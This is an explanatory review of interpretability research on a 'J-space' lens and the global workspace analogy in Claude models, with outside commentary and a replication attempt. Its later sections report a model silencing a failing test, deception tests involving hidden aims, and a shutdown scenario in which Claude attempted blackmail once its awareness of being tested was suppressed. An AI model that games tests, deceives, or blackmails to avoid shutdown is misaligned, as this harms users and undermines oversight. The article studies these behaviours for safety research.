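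This result is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on what the model says. A better test is whether other representations of the same concept work equally well. The researchers recorded the model's average activation when it was about to answer "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then made swaps of equal size with each part of the vector. The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part, but in 5% with the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, the remainder had no effect. Since the remainder contains most of the vector, this is good evidence that the model's reports depend on the small part that the lens identifies.

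People can also keep something in mind while doing something else. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. People told not to think of a white bear show a similar effect.

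In another experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. The concept appeared anyway in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model notices its own failure. But because the model almost always failed, the experiment can't show whether it was reacting to the failure or to the instruction.

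### Reasoning and flexible use

The lens can also show steps that the model never writes down. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, a similar swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

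The researchers tested whether the "ant" direction worked only because it happened to contain a little of the direction for "6". They compared swapping the animal with swapping the answer itself. If the animal swap worked only by bringing in the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. Instead, the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that later layers did look up the number of legs.

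To test flexible use, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions. If France enters a workspace that many processes can read, then replacing it with China should change the answer whether the question is about the capital, the language or the continent. It did in the published example. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76 (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

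Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept, and number words did worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the directions for number words may match its working representation poorly. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell which. So although the successes are evidence that some concepts have widely used representations, the failures are weaker evidence that other concepts lack them.

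### Spanish into French

The workspace theory also predicts that routine tasks won't need the workspace. This prediction is risky because the same information can serve both routine and deliberate tasks. Gurnee and colleagues tested it with passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave the model one of several tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question.

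| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

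Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language followed the swap almost every time, while its continuations and its detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so the name's presence wasn't enough to tell which tasks used it. Someone who had read only the lens would probably have expected the model to continue in French.

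The swap didn't change the passage, so the model could still identify Spanish from the passage's positions when it continued the text. It could have used those positions to name the language too, but it used the swapped value instead. The experiment therefore separates two routes to the same information. It doesn't show that the route for continuing a text avoids the J-space everywhere.

A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The model can continue such text and break lines at about the right place, which requires it to keep track of the number of characters. While it was only continuing the text, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the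 number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines, but without numbers present, the swap had little to act on. The stronger finding is that the numbers appeared only when a question required them.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-space's contents in general. At each position, they removed the ten most active token directions over a range of layers, sparing any token the model was likely to say next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage. It did better on mathematical word problems if it could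 write out the steps, perhaps because the text then held what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Anthropic summarised this publicly by saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too strong for a model that could still answer exam questions. It also isn't obvious why answering those questions should count as routine when translation does not. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that researchers could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The experiments on language and line length avoid this problem because the researchers divided the tasks beforehand.

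### Training the model for an interruption that never comes

The analogy also led to a prediction about training. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should change how it reasons even without interruptions. Gurnee and colleagues call this method *counterfactual reflection training* and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5.

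1. They took ten thousand tasks, had the model start work on each and stopped it at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write a reflection, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution (its written guidelines for Claude's conduct) to draw on.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the unfinished task and the question alone.

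In one training example, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and the reflection described this as deceptive. The training never rewarded the model for behaving differently in the task itself.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an agent found no bugs and planted one itself. In 100 others, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (fully honest) to 1. To check whether the J-space was responsible, the researchers also removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

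| Test | Original model | After training | Original, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aims | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model much more honest on both tests. In the first, removing the directions reduced the gap between the trained and original models from 0.18 to 0.03, so almost all of the benefit depended on them. In the second, the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained. The trained model's deception rose from 0.05 to 0.23 in that test, but part of that rise was unrelated to what training added, because the removal also made the original model more deceptive.

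The prediction was unusual enough that its success is some evidence for a workspace, but other accounts would also have predicted it. Training on thousands of honest reflections could make a model more honest in general, whether or not it has a workspace. Training another copy on the same reflections, attached to the wrong tasks, could test this. If that copy improved as much, the benefit wouldn't depend on what the model was ready to say about the situation at hand.

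### Ignition, capacity and loops

Anthropic published three invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache wrote one of them, and some of their objections to an early draft of the paper led the team to run new experiments.

Dehaene and Naccache objected that the draft showed no ignition. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness produces either a full response or a weak one that fades, and rarely anything between. They proposed giving the model a stimulus of varying strength and checking whether the J-space switched on abruptly. The team responded by mixing the vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

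input = (1 − α) · country B + α · country A

In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as α rose from 0 to 1. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at some value of α. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation. But the jump appeared in the whole activation, and the J-space part developed it only somewhat more quickly. The result is consistent with ignition, but also with a network that simply determines which country the sentence is about before using that information.

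They also thought that a workspace with 25 active concepts was suspiciously large, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The team then gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of the words the model had read, and one or two at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens soon showed nearly the whole list, including words that the model hadn't reached yet. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. The 25 active directions therefore seem to represent a few ideas, each made up of many related words, which is closer to the human figure.

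A more basic difference is that transformers lack loops. In the brain, signals that travel back and forth keep a thought active, but information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can do whatever a loop could do in the same number of steps, and that the model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. Dehaene and Naccache agree that both points reduce the difference. Attention also lets the model retrieve earlier activations exactly, so it has less need to keep information in its workspace than a person, who may not recover a lost thought so easily.

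The most useful part of their commentary may be the tests they borrowed from psychology. In one, people have to avoid giving the obvious answer, which is thought to require conscious control. The Anthropic team adapted it with passages such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country the passage implied or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. The model seems to need this representation to avoid the obvious answer but not to give it, which few people would have guessed from the lens alone.

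They also suggested testing whether the model needs the J-space to connect events across a delay. In the team's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space's contents makes the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent.

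### A set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, ask what the experiments establish. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the last.

- *Privileged set*: the model can report some of its representations and reason with them flexibly.
- *Privileged stream*: these representations also belong together, because shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
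- *Global workspace*: the stream also links specialised modules, has limited room and sends its contents to all of them.

They find the evidence strong for a privileged set of representations but only suggestive for a stream, because the model might instead have many separate mechanisms that each make some representations available. The representations used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing could be largely unrelated and still show up in the same lens.

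The evidence for shared mechanisms comes mainly from the model's weights. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified the lens's directions about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% of attention heads in these layers that seemed best at copying the directions from one position to another. They then planted a concept in the user's message and asked the model what it had detected. The model named the concept in up to 54% of trials, but in only 9% after they disabled these heads. Disabling other heads in the same layers did not cause a comparable drop.

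Butlin and his co-authors reply that the lens selects directions for their large effect on later layers, so we would expect them to be unusually influential even if each works in its own way. The scores for the attention heads are also averages, so a head might carry only some of the directions. The first objection applies less to the experiment in which the model named planted concepts, which shows that one small group of heads matters for many concepts, although it covers only one kind of report.

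The capacity measurements have a related weakness. The lens can find only concepts that have a single token, so it may miss a concept such as "sheepdog" and undercount what the workspace holds. It may also overcount, as the experiments with lists of animals suggest, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model has separate modules and don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They use "global workspace" for something that does many of the same jobs as the theory's workspace without having the same architecture. Butlin and his co-authors accept that use of the name, but note that it differs from what the theory's proponents have usually meant.

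### An attempt to replicate the results

Neel Nanda, who worked on the clock network and now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, tried some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He and two colleagues built a lens from just 25 short prompts. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the individual results are mixed.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
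|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping a concept across languages | Replicated |
| Dividing the layers into early, middle and late | Similar, but less clear |
| Changing a step in a two-step question | Weak effect; swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Did not replicate |
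| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda thinks the last two failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. He also suspects that his two-step questions were too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris whose representations may be closely related. Swapping the representation of France could then work largely by changing that of Paris. The comparison of layers is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but the evidence for silent reasoning in Qwen, which is central to the analogy, is still weak.

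*JLence*, a later project, rebuilt the method from its published description for four smaller open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its author checked the computed Jacobian against the effects of small changes to the activations, and the two agreed to within 1% or 2%. This confirms that the code calculates the right quantity, but it doesn't test whether small models have a workspace.

Nanda and his colleagues also reported a new finding, which involves the Chinese tokens for whole phrases in Qwen's vocabulary. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed tokens that mean "what does it mean". When they subtracted the directions for these tokens, the model more often missed the joke in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised the nutritional value of eggs. They chose the examples by hand and call the result preliminary. If it holds up, it suggests that the lens can sometimes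 reveal what the model is about to do as well as what it is representing.

Nanda has more doubts about experiments in which the model writes a long answer after an edit. In one, Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said that the situation was a test. When they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to keep the model well behaved. Nanda points out that the edit may simply stop the model from writing such words, and that a model that hasn't written "this is a test" is less likely to act as if it were one. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about silent recognition. Researchers could check by banning the same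 words from the output while leaving the activations alone.

### What the theory added

Nanda considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting claim in the paper, and he offers an explanation of the J-space that doesn't need it. A model that answers a two-step question must store the result of the first step in the residual stream, because later layers can read it only from there. If many circuits produce or use the concept "basketball", sharing one direction for it is efficient. That direction will probably also make the model output the word "basketball", since the model often has to do that. A concept that one circuit passes to just one other doesn't need a shared direction.

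This explanation accounts for much of what the experiments found, including the link between report and reasoning, the use of one representation in many tasks, and line breaks that don't depend on any number the lens can detect. It also allows for a limit on capacity, since superposition works only if few features are active together. But Nanda wrote it after reading the results, and explaining a pattern is easier than predicting it. He already suspected that something like the J-space existed, but the directed control of its contents surprised him.

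So far, the theory has been useful mainly for suggesting experiments. Someone with only the lens could have found that "spider" appears before "8" and swapped it for "ant". Without the theory, they would have had less reason to give the same information to a routine task and a deliberate one, to test whether the model needs "France" in order to avoid saying it, or to train a model on answers to questions that nobody would ask. The findings about Claude from these experiments hold even if the analogy is wrong.

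As an explanation, the theory adds much less to the lens and the swaps. It goes beyond Nanda's account by proposing competition for entry, specialised modules and loops that sustain a thought. The evidence for competition is early, Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that there are specialised modules, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. The theory also doesn't yet help much with new cases. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space, so they have to try a swap to find out whether it changes the answer.
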